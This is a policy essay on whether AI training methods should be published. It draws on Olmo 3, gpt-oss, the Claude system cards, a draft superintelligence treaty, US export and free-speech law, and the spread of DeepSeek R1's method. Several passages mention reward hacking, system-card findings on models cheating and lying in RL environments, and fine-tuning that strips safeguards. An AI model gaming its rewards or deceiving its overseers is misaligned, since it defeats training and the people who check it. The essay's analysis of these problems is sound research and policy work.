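# Restricting the publication of AI training methods: costs to alignment research and reproducibility

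## What a training method is, and what can be withheld

Chatbots, coding agents and similar AI systems run on models, which are very large collections of numbers (parameters, or weights) that determine how the system responds to an input. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them in response to data until the model performs well. A training method is any technique that changes a model's parameters or prepares what the model learns from. Examples include algorithms, procedures for cleaning data and rules for rewarding good answers.

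People disagree about whether these methods should be published. Companies and governments have a reason to withhold some of them, because anyone can use a published method, including someone who wants to build a dangerous system. But withholding methods makes it harder for researchers to check each other's results. It also hinders alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes do this research as well as companies. For example, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) has authors at MIT, the Montreal institute Mila, the nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

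### How a developer trains a model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so an outsider can follow one of them from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the larger of the two sizes, which has 32 billion parameters. Training began with pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a huge body of text. The text ran to about 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Ai2 then added 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material with a lot of maths and code, and another 100 billion that included many long documents.

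Much of the method at this stage lies in preparing the data. Ai2 had to remove duplicates across trillions of tokens, turn scientific PDFs into plain text and decide how often to repeat the best documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text competently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Ai2 could have withheld the data, the code that cleaned the data and ran the training, the logs, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. It could also have withheld the checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

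Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Ai2 used about 2.25 million examples for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning in those examples. Ai2 then used preference tuning, which takes pairs of answers to the same question and shifts the model's parameters towards the better answer in each pair. The better answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the worse ones from a far smaller Qwen3 model.

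Ai2 tested two ways of using the better answers at this stage. When it trained a development model further on those answers alone, the model's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When it trained the same model on the contrast between better and worse answers, the score rose to 72.9. A training method includes knowledge like this, which nobody could work out from the finished weights.

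The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. The tasks, the tools the model may use and the program that scores its attempts together make up an environment. Ai2's set had roughly 100,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat, with a different scorer for each. The maths scorer compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The coding scorer runs the model's code against a set of tests. Open-ended chat has no single right answer, so a second language model gives each response a mark between 0 and 1. These scoring choices are called the reward design, and small differences in them matter. For code, Ai2 tried both rewarding the share of tests passed and giving a reward only when every test passed. A program that passes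 half its tests earns partial reward under the first rule and none under the second.

Environments for agents are more elaborate. Gigazine (2026), in *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*, reported on how Ai2 trains models to do research on the web. A single investigation can involve more than 100 searches, and a training run about 10 million. Search fees alone for an earlier Ai2 model came to about $5,000 per run. For its successor, announced on December 1, 2026, Ai2 built a framework that writes the questions and scoring criteria and collects the relevant web pages in advance, so that the model can practise without using a live search service. The framework also stores irrelevant pages to keep the practice close to real searching. Such an environment takes real work to build, and its maker can publish or withhold it whether or not the model is released.

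A recipe describes a training run in enough detail to repeat it, including the stages, data mix, algorithm, settings and code. A published method is one part of a recipe, and most recipes use many methods published by others. For example, Ai2's RL algorithm starts from one that other researchers published in 2024 and adds improvements from at least four later papers.

A recipe mostly saves its reader the work of searching for good settings. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training, especially of RL, is underdeveloped, so developers have to find these settings by experiment. For supervised fine-tuning alone, Ai2 tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 GPUs (specialised computing chips) for 36 hours. Someone with the recipe can start with the settings Ai2 chose. The code also saves time. An RL run on the smaller Olmo 3 model took about 15 days with the first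 version of Ai2's software and 6 days with a later version, and the final performance was similar.

The whole 32-billion-parameter run took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. That figure covers applying a recipe Ai2 had already worked out on smaller models and excludes the research that produced the recipe.

### Degrees of openness

Olmo 3 is one of the few fully open models, meaning its developer published the weights, data, code, recipe and intermediate checkpoints. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and methods are public. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes that most models marketed as "open source" are actually open-weight models.

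OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify them, but withheld much of the training method. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail, including the number of layers and the pattern of connections within them, and gives the computing time for the larger model as 2.1 million GPU-hours. It describes the data only briefly, as a text-only dataset "with trillions of tokens" and a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It gives even less detail on reinforcement learning, stating that the techniques were similar to those used for o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, and that the problems came from coding, maths, science "and more". A competent engineer could use the card to rebuild the architecture but not to repeat the training.

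With a closed model, outsiders get neither the weights nor the training recipe and use the model through the developer's own service or a cloud provider. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, nearly all of them about testing, with less than one page on training data and process. That section describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. According to the same section, post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. A later section includes some findings about training, on cheating and lying in RL environments, but the card does not give the training recipe. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of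 the model's June predecessors as undisclosed. Anthropic also publishes a separate document for the European market on another model, Claude Opus 5, but as its title, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), suggests, it summarizes the data without providing them.

| | Olmo 3 (fully open) | gpt-oss (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final and intermediate | Final only | None |
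| Training data | Published in full | Outline | Outline |
| Training code | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| RL tasks and scoring | Published | One or two sentences | Withheld |
| Settings | Published | Withheld | Withheld |

Closed release is the norm among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from that month by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, including Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to the model in the table. Nobody outside those companies can download any of the eight models.

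Even Olmo 3 is not fully open. It was trained on reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are open-weight models, and Ai2 could not publish what went into training them.

### Weights without methods, methods without weights

Developers decide separately whether to release weights and whether to publish methods, and can do one without the other, so the table is not a single scale from open to closed. For example, to find out what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biological and cyber tasks. It described the exercise and published the test results in the model card, but did not release the altered models.

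Someone who has a model's weights can run it, examine its internals and train it further, but still doesn't know what data it was trained on or what was rewarded during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Ai2's previous generation of models, calls open weights "only the final artifacts" of a complicated process and says they are insufficient by themselves for many kinds of research.

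Most published experiments on reinforcement learning start from open-weight models with undisclosed training data. If that data included the test questions, a higher score may be weak evidence about the method under study. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards raised scores about as much as correct ones did. An experimenter who can't see the data has no good way to rule out that it included the test questions.

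The other example is filtering, which means removing dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that in several studies filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about biological weapons and related risks, while another study found that the filtering in gpt-oss had not worked. One can't tell from the weights whether filtering is unreliable or that particular filter was poor. To find out, one would need to compare how much data developers removed and how much computing they used to do it, but Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit these details.

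Withholding a pretraining recipe matters mostly to organisations that already have a lot of computing power, whereas withholding weights matters to nearly everyone. Turning the Olmo 3 recipe into a model takes about a thousand GPUs for eight weeks, while the smaller gpt-oss model, whose weights are public, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Post-training methods are a less clear-cut case, because people can apply them to somebody else's weights. For example, Ai2 made its December 2026 web-research model by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model that Ai2 had not pretrained. The gains from this stage can be large relative to the computing time. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, about a twelfth of the computing time of the original project, and the score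 on one test of instruction following rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Open weights and a published post-training method are more useful together than separately, both to alignment researchers and to people with bad intentions.

A developer cannot take back model weights once people have downloaded them, or a training method once enough people have read the paper. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights were being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

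### Three causes of withholding

Training methods stay unpublished because of commercial secrecy, a researcher's own caution, or a legal ban. These cases look the same from outside, but their downsides and remedies differ.

Commercial secrecy probably accounts for most withholding of training methods. Companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data, train and fine-tune, according to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), a comparison of AI with computer security, and trade secrets are among the standard arguments against greater transparency. This secrecy can cover a wide range of methods, because a company has a motive to hide anything that gives it an edge over competitors, and the motive is just as strong when the method is harmless or would make everybody's models safer. The secrecy can also be relaxed. The company can share a method under a confidentiality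 agreement, sell it, or publish it once rivals have caught up, and a regulator can require disclosure.

Caution is narrower, because a researcher or company withholds only the work it judges would do more harm than good in public and publishes the rest. OpenAI seems to have done this with its altered gpt-oss models. Whoever made the judgment can revisit it, or show the work privately to a colleague who needs it. But outsiders have to take the judgment on trust, and a company that cites caution may also have commercial reasons for withholding the work.

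A company can give both motives in the same paragraph. In June 2026 Anthropic announced limits on how far Claude would help with frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage from the system card. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can accelerate their own development, which is a safety concern. In the next sentence, it added that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. These limits applied to a model's help rather than to publication, but the two motives are also hard to separate when a company withholds a method.

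Legal prohibition is different because it also binds people who want to publish. Governments can already act on models by legal order. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a third-party archive page, records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive. That order concerned access to models, whereas a ban on publishing methods would cover papers, code and perhaps conversations. Depending on its wording, it could make private sharing between colleagues an offence. It would also apply to organisations that now publish everything. Ai2, for example, has no trade secret to protect in Olmo 3, and caution has not stopped it from releasing the full recipe, but a statute could prevent such a release. Any exemption, licence or expiry date would have to be written into the law itself.

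## What existing and proposed restrictions forbid

A legal ban on publishing training methods would have to define which methods it covers. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose governance team argues that AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building such AI until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, and they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. Current US law is much looser and mostly does not restrict methods that have already been published.

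### Training limits in the draft agreement

Article II of the draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" very broadly. The definition covers model architectures, optimizers (the rules that turn errors into parameter updates), ways of splitting text into tokens, data curation and generation, ways of spreading a run over many chips, training algorithms (including those for reinforcement learning), and post-training. The only stated exception is for methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting (wording the input to get a better answer). The definition would cover nearly everything in the Olmo 3 recipe.

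The draft also limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² FLOP and these limits need permission, and developers may do smaller runs without telling anyone. The post-training limit is meant to cover models that already exist. Many of them have open weights that can't be recalled, but governments could still prevent large-scale changes to them.

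Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. This exceeds the treaty's limit, so repeating the run would be illegal, even for someone with the complete training recipe, unless the treaty's technical body granted an exemption. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b took roughly four and five times the limit, respectively.

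For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to check that the code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist and approve the run in writing. A new alignment method would not be on the list. Its inventors could try it in small runs, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at larger scale. It would therefore be hard to collect convincing evidence for a method before the technical body had approved it.

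The technical body may exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Alignment research is not among the named examples, but the body could exempt other activities it considers safe.

Many alignment experiments would fall below the lowest threshold. By the same rule of thumb, someone could fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to do that much computing.

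### What Article VIII prohibits

Article VIII applies to research of any size. The drafters did not want to rely on computing limits alone, because developing new methods often takes few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips.

Article VIII mainly restricts research into improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities in the direction of superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to build such systems. It also restricts the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and methods of training across scattered machines that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling,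 stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

Under the draft, a Research Controls division inside the technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research if they accepted monitoring and let the division review their work. Nobody could do prohibited research, and governments could not assist, encourage or share it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. These duties would fall on governments, which would need domestic laws to bind the universities, companies and people under their jurisdiction.

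The paragraph that bans publication in journals would also ban sharing a prohibited result privately, supervising a student's project on it, or arranging a collaboration. It is unclear whether a lecture on a method published years earlier would count as teaching prohibited research.

An earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was stricter. Its *Article VIII* restricted any change to frontier training methods that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". That wording covered even a one per cent gain, as well as methods for running finished models more efficiently. The earlier version also restricted training methods suited to consumer hardware and all AI research outside machine learning.

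The November 2025 text adds "significantly" and "dramatically" and drops deployment and use. It now restricts methods for ordinary hardware only if they would help someone evade the treaty's controls. The new Article VIII no longer uses the broad Article II definition.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the article, partly undo this narrowing in their commentary, where they write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or increase its capabilities. An official guided by the commentary would ban much more research than one who read only the article.

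Each government would set up an agency to tell researchers in neighbouring fields what is restricted and to punish violations. The United States and China could interview researchers, station auditors in some organisations and monitor the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics. The earlier *Article IX* would also have let inspectors track those people's whereabouts, but the later draft drops this.

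### Review before publication

The draft agreement has no procedure for catching a prohibited paper before it appears. Scher suggests one, pre-publication review, in a catalogue of 28 mechanisms, most of them ways to check that countries are complying. High-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results to the authorities before publishing them, and reviewers, perhaps using automated classifiers, would check the results for restricted research.

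"High-risk" can apply to people whose permitted work resembles restricted research, even if no one suspects them of wrongdoing. A team that invents training methods for alignment fits that description well. Such a team might also have to register its research plans in advance. Computer scientists often develop their code in public repositories, and Scher notes that this practice would have to change for high-risk work.

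Scher expects automation to make registration much faster than the reviews medical researchers go through, but concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. Automated review could also be crude. Another mechanism in the catalogue is an AI system that checks code at high-risk organisations for violations. In Scher's example, the system flags code as restricted because it implements a novel training algorithm. A classifier built on that rule would flag every new alignment method that works through training.

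The catalogue also includes securing AI organisations' existing algorithms and data to prevent publication or leaks. Scher gives high-quality RL environments as an example of such data.

### Five alignment methods at the boundary

Article VIII restricts methods based on their effect on capability and has no exemption for alignment research. Developers could probably keep using the known versions of common alignment methods, since the article restricts improvements. It is less clear whether researchers could develop and publish better versions.

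In learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. This aims to produce a model that does what its users want, but a model that follows instructions reliably is also more capable in most practical ways. Ai2's preference tuning, which works on the same principle but without human judges, raised a development model's average benchmark score by 2.6 points. The earlier treaty draft would have restricted a new technique with an effect of that size. It is unclear whether the gain would be "significant" under the later draft.

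Many systems use a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, to grade the first model's attempts during RL. Researchers want reward models that are harder to exploit, because a weak one encourages reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. But a better reward model also raises capability, because RL can improve a model only as far as the scoring can distinguish good work from bad. One that graded difficult scientific work well would be very useful to somebody building a more powerful system. Of the five methods considered here, this is the one the November 2025 text is most likely to restrict.

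Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data limits what a model learns, so Article VIII should not restrict research on it. However, the software that finds dangerous documents resembles the software that finds badly written or repetitive ones, and cleaner text lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing. Governments might also want to require filtering. Scher suggests that a treaty could cap code at 5 per cent of training data to keep models from learning to do AI research. Regulators would then need good evidence of how well filters work, which Casper and colleagues already find hard to get from model cards.

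Another common method is a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point during RL. Write *r* for the reward an answer earns, π for the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀ for the probability that the original model would have given it. The program then maximises the average of

*r* − β log(π / π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts away from its earlier behaviour, which discourages it from adopting strange answers that happen to fool the scorer. A large β also limits how much the model can learn, while a well-chosen one can stop a run from breaking down and so save computing time. A better penalty probably would not increase capabilities "significantly". It would still be a new training technique, so anyone using it in a run above 10²² FLOP would need it on the whitelist.

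Automated red-teaming uses one model to write inputs that make another model misbehave. Searching for such inputs does not change the target's parameters, so it is close to prompting, and the results are the kind of safety evaluation the technical body may exempt. Red-teaming becomes a training method when a developer trains the attacking model to find better attacks, or trains the target on the attacks that worked. This training mostly improves robustness, but a program that keeps producing harder problems for a model to practise on can also teach it general skills.

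No official has ruled on any of these methods, so the table gives only a reading of the three wordings.

| Would research on a better version be restricted? | Earlier draft | November 2025 article | November 2025 commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Yes | If the gain is large | Yes |
| Reward models | Yes | Quite possibly | Yes |
| Filtering of pretraining data | If it makes training more efficient | Unlikely | If it might make training more efficient |
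| Penalty for drifting from the start | Probably | Unlikely | Probably |
| Automated red-teaming | If training adds general skill | Unlikely | If training might add general skill |

The treaty depends on this research going well. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving such problems and experts agree on which methods work. Until then, those researchers would have to develop and test their methods under Article VIII.

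### Who would settle the hard cases

The drafters do not expect wording alone to settle such cases. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and they would leave the details to the Research Controls division. Researchers could ask the division whether a project was legal, or ask it to move the boundary. Scher and colleagues compare the division's role to that of the US agency that makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information is secret. The United States and China could veto the division's changes, and the drafters want careful review partly because overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions. Leaving the details to the division is a reasonable way to handle vague words like "significantly", because no fixed text could keep up with AI research, and researchers would have little to fear from vague wording if they could get a reliable ruling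 within a week.

Many researchers would leave the area before anyone ruled on whether their work was banned, because they could go to prison for guessing wrong and would lose only a paper by dropping the project. Scher counts on much the same caution to make the treaty work. He expects criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment to cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate is for banned research, but university lawyers and funders would probably be cautious about alignment work that looks similar. Scher also warns that poorly implemented restrictions could damage research outside the ban.

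How many people would leave depends partly on details missing from the draft. It sets no deadline for the division's answers and does not protect researchers who rely on them. The head of the technical body could also change the boundary immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. A company with a legal department could manage this uncertainty, but a doctoral student choosing a three-year project might not. Setting a deadline and granting immunity to anyone who follows the division's answers would address much of the objection.

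### Export rules and published information

In the United States, export controls are the existing rules that come closest to restricting AI methods. A company may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send controlled technology abroad. Sharing it with a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

In January 2025 the Bureau added entry 4E091, for AI model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covers closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and excludes open-weight models. That threshold is a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. The entry governs the transfer of weights, not training or the methods behind the weights. The Bureau does not currently enforce it, according to Tech Policy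 Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

The exclusion for published information matters more for methods. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes the 2025 rule's exemption for weights that someone has "published", as the general export regulations define the term. Technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A training paper or code repository that anyone can read and share also fits that definition.

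A researcher may need a licence to show a controlled method privately to a foreign colleague, but not to post it publicly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export, but not source code, the version that people write and read. Unpublished training code is usually source code, so export officials could restrict it more easily than the compiled program.

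The policy debate has mostly been about weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. The question came up again after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. In September 2026, Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* argued that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

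Methods are even harder to control after publication, because a reader can remember one and explain it in different words. The main opportunities to restrict a method therefore come before publication, through the author, the employer, the funder and the journal. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that governments trying to restrict domestic research could look first at publication and funding.

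An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, is more skeptical of export controls, arguing that they may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open-weight releases, fine-tuning communities and networks of developers on every continent. People in those communities share methods as well as weights, so controlling only weights would leave much of this activity unrestricted.

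### The First Amendment and prior restraint

A US ban on publishing training methods would also have to survive the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat weights and algorithms differently. Weights are instructions for a machine, and people don't use them to explain ideas to each other. Engineers write, read and argue about training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects those. The case law is unsettled, and one of the main decisions, from a 1990s dispute over encryption software, is not binding on courts in general. If Mark and Scher are right, though, the government could restrict a model's weights more easily than a paper explaining how to make them.

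A law that classified AI research and blocked its publication would be a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing classified Defense Department research, and lost. Mark and Scher take from the case the test of whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. The government's classification of the papers was not enough to justify blocking publication.

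Most research on training methods would fail that test. A paper on reward models does no immediate damage, and any harm it contributed to would require further research and a lot of computing power. Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy, but they conceded in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential as the government had with nuclear weapons. They also found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even the risk of extinction. Their concession carries weight because Aaron Scher also helped write the draft treaty.

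Mark and Scher still think a prior restraint could survive in some cases. In 1979, a federal court stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the case ended before a higher court could rule. For AI, they think the government would need hard evidence of the danger, and the classification law would have to include provisions that justify a prior restraint. A court might accept a restraint on a paper that showed how to train a model to design pathogens on cheap hardware. It would be much less likely to accept a ban on all research that "might" increase capabilities, which is how the treaty's commentary describes what would be restricted.

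Licensing is easier to defend, because courts can accept a licence requirement for speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher apply this argument to the release of models. Pre-publication review would in effect be a licence for papers, but a court might still treat it as an ordinary prior restraint. The draft treaty would need changes to pass even the more lenient test, since it gives researchers neither a deadline for decisions nor a right of appeal. Congress could add both when it turned the treaty into US law.

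Mark and Scher expect constitutional protection to cover academic work, but think courts may give commercial research less protection. A US ban might therefore be easiest to enforce against companies, which already keep most of their training methods secret.

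## The case for restriction: how published methods spread capability

The main argument for keeping training methods out of print is about diffusion, the spread of the ability to build capable models to people who did not have it. The argument has five premises:

1. A published method lets other people reach a capability sooner or more cheaply.
2. Some of those people will misuse the capability, or the faster pace will leave less time for safety work.
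3. Nobody can undo publication.
4. Withholding the method would delay those people by enough to matter.
5. The delay is worth more than the research lost.

All five have to hold. It is fairly easy to show that publication helps other developers, but much harder to show how long secrecy would delay them.

### DeepSeek's R1 and its reproductions

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before it answers, but did not publish the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar performance, along with a paper on how it was made. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes applying reinforcement learning with very simple rewards to DeepSeek-V3, a base model from the month before. For the first version, R1-Zero, the scorer checked only whether the final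 answer was right and whether the response followed the required format.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), came from a 2024 DeepSeek paper. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and the program gives each answer a reward *r*. It then calculates the answer's advantage:

*A* = (*r* − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

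Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing time. During the R1-Zero run, the model's score on AIME 2024, a US maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

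Other groups started copying the method within days. TinyZero, a Berkeley project from late January, applied reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle, and its makers said it cost under $30. In February the DeepScaleR project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 maths problems for about $4,500. Both projects were much smaller than R1. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 in computing, on top of about $5.6 million for V3.

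In May 2025, Zhang, Deng and colleagues published a survey of the reproductions, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. It compares 15 reinforcement learning projects from outside DeepSeek and lists 16 public datasets for this kind of training. They note that DeepSeek had not released its training data or many of its settings, so the other groups had to work these out. DeepSeek published more of the settings in a later version of its paper.

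Some groups also improved the algorithm. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a first run of GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 30 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. Yu and colleagues then changed how far each update could move the model and which questions it trained on, among other things, and reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They published their code and 17,000 maths problems. The gap between 30 and 47 is a measure of the know-how that papers leave out, but Yu and colleagues closed it in only about two months.

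The chain is good evidence that publication helps followers, but DeepSeek released R1's weights at the same time as the method. Several projects fine-tuned smaller models on R1's answers, which required access to the model but not the paper. One of these used 1.4 million examples and scored 72.7 on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's own fine-tuned model of the same size. Another scored 57.1 with only 817 examples. The reinforcement learning projects are better evidence about the method, since ten of the 15 started from Qwen2.5 models rather than DeepSeek's own.

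The scores may be slightly inflated. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the fine-tuning projects reported properly removing test questions from the training data.

### How much a published method saves

Publishing a language model's details had a smaller effect in the years after GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings in 2020 but kept the weights and training code private. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer research group, based the settings for its GPT-NeoX-20B on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for better ones.

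Case studies of nine such models, done in 2022, include estimates of how much these details helped. Copying the settings probably saved EleutherAI about two weeks, and having OpenAI's training code would have saved it about two months. The same code would have saved Meta, which had more engineers, only about two weeks. Knowing all the settings was worth about 8 per cent of the computing cost of a copy (plausible range 1 to 20 per cent). These are informed guesses, but they suggest that published details help small groups much more than large ones.

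The case studies also looked at why developers published. Almost all of the nine developers disclosed their algorithms and settings, although only EleutherAI released its full training dataset. The most likely reasons were the norms of academic research and the need to hire good researchers, who want other people to be able to check and admire their work. Companies also had commercial reasons both to publish and to withhold. Nvidia released the code for its Megatron model, which encouraged people to train on Nvidia chips, but kept the weights. A former Google engineer said the company held back its LaMDA model mainly for ethical reasons. As models became more valuable, the reasons for secrecy were likely to outweigh the reasons to publish, and frontier developers now publish much less.

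In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the benchmark scores and training compute of 809 models. They estimate that progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. This estimate includes shared progress however it spread, so published papers can account for only part of it.

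The same study found that more computing accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, while methods mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and proprietary techniques contributing about equally. Published methods therefore most help developers who are behind and short of chips, the same developers a restriction would be meant to slow down.

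### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Developers who catch up faster are a problem only if they do harm or increase the pressure on everyone else. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), set out how to judge whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. It also depends on how many more people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

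Computer security has a strong tradition of disclosure because these conditions often favour defenders. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, its maker can write a patch and send it to most users within days. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI, because many of its harms exploit people and institutions, which are slow to change. For example, a software update can't make people less susceptible to convincing fraud.

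By these standards, publishing R1's method does not look especially dangerous. DeepSeek had already shown that a company could match o1 without being told how, and a user of the method still needed a good base model and a supply of problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's reasoning could make a plan for building explosives more workable if someone got past its safeguards, and that further fine-tuning could remove those safeguards. Both risks come mainly from access to the model, so they concern the release of weights more than the publication of the method.

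But the method would also work on harmful tasks. Guo and colleagues expect this kind of training to succeed at any task a program can score reliably, and a program can easily check whether a model has broken into a computer. The projects in the survey came from companies and universities working mostly on maths and code, but a criminal group would be unlikely to publish its results. Nobody has a good count of how many people have misused a published training method, so this part of the argument rests on what attackers could do.

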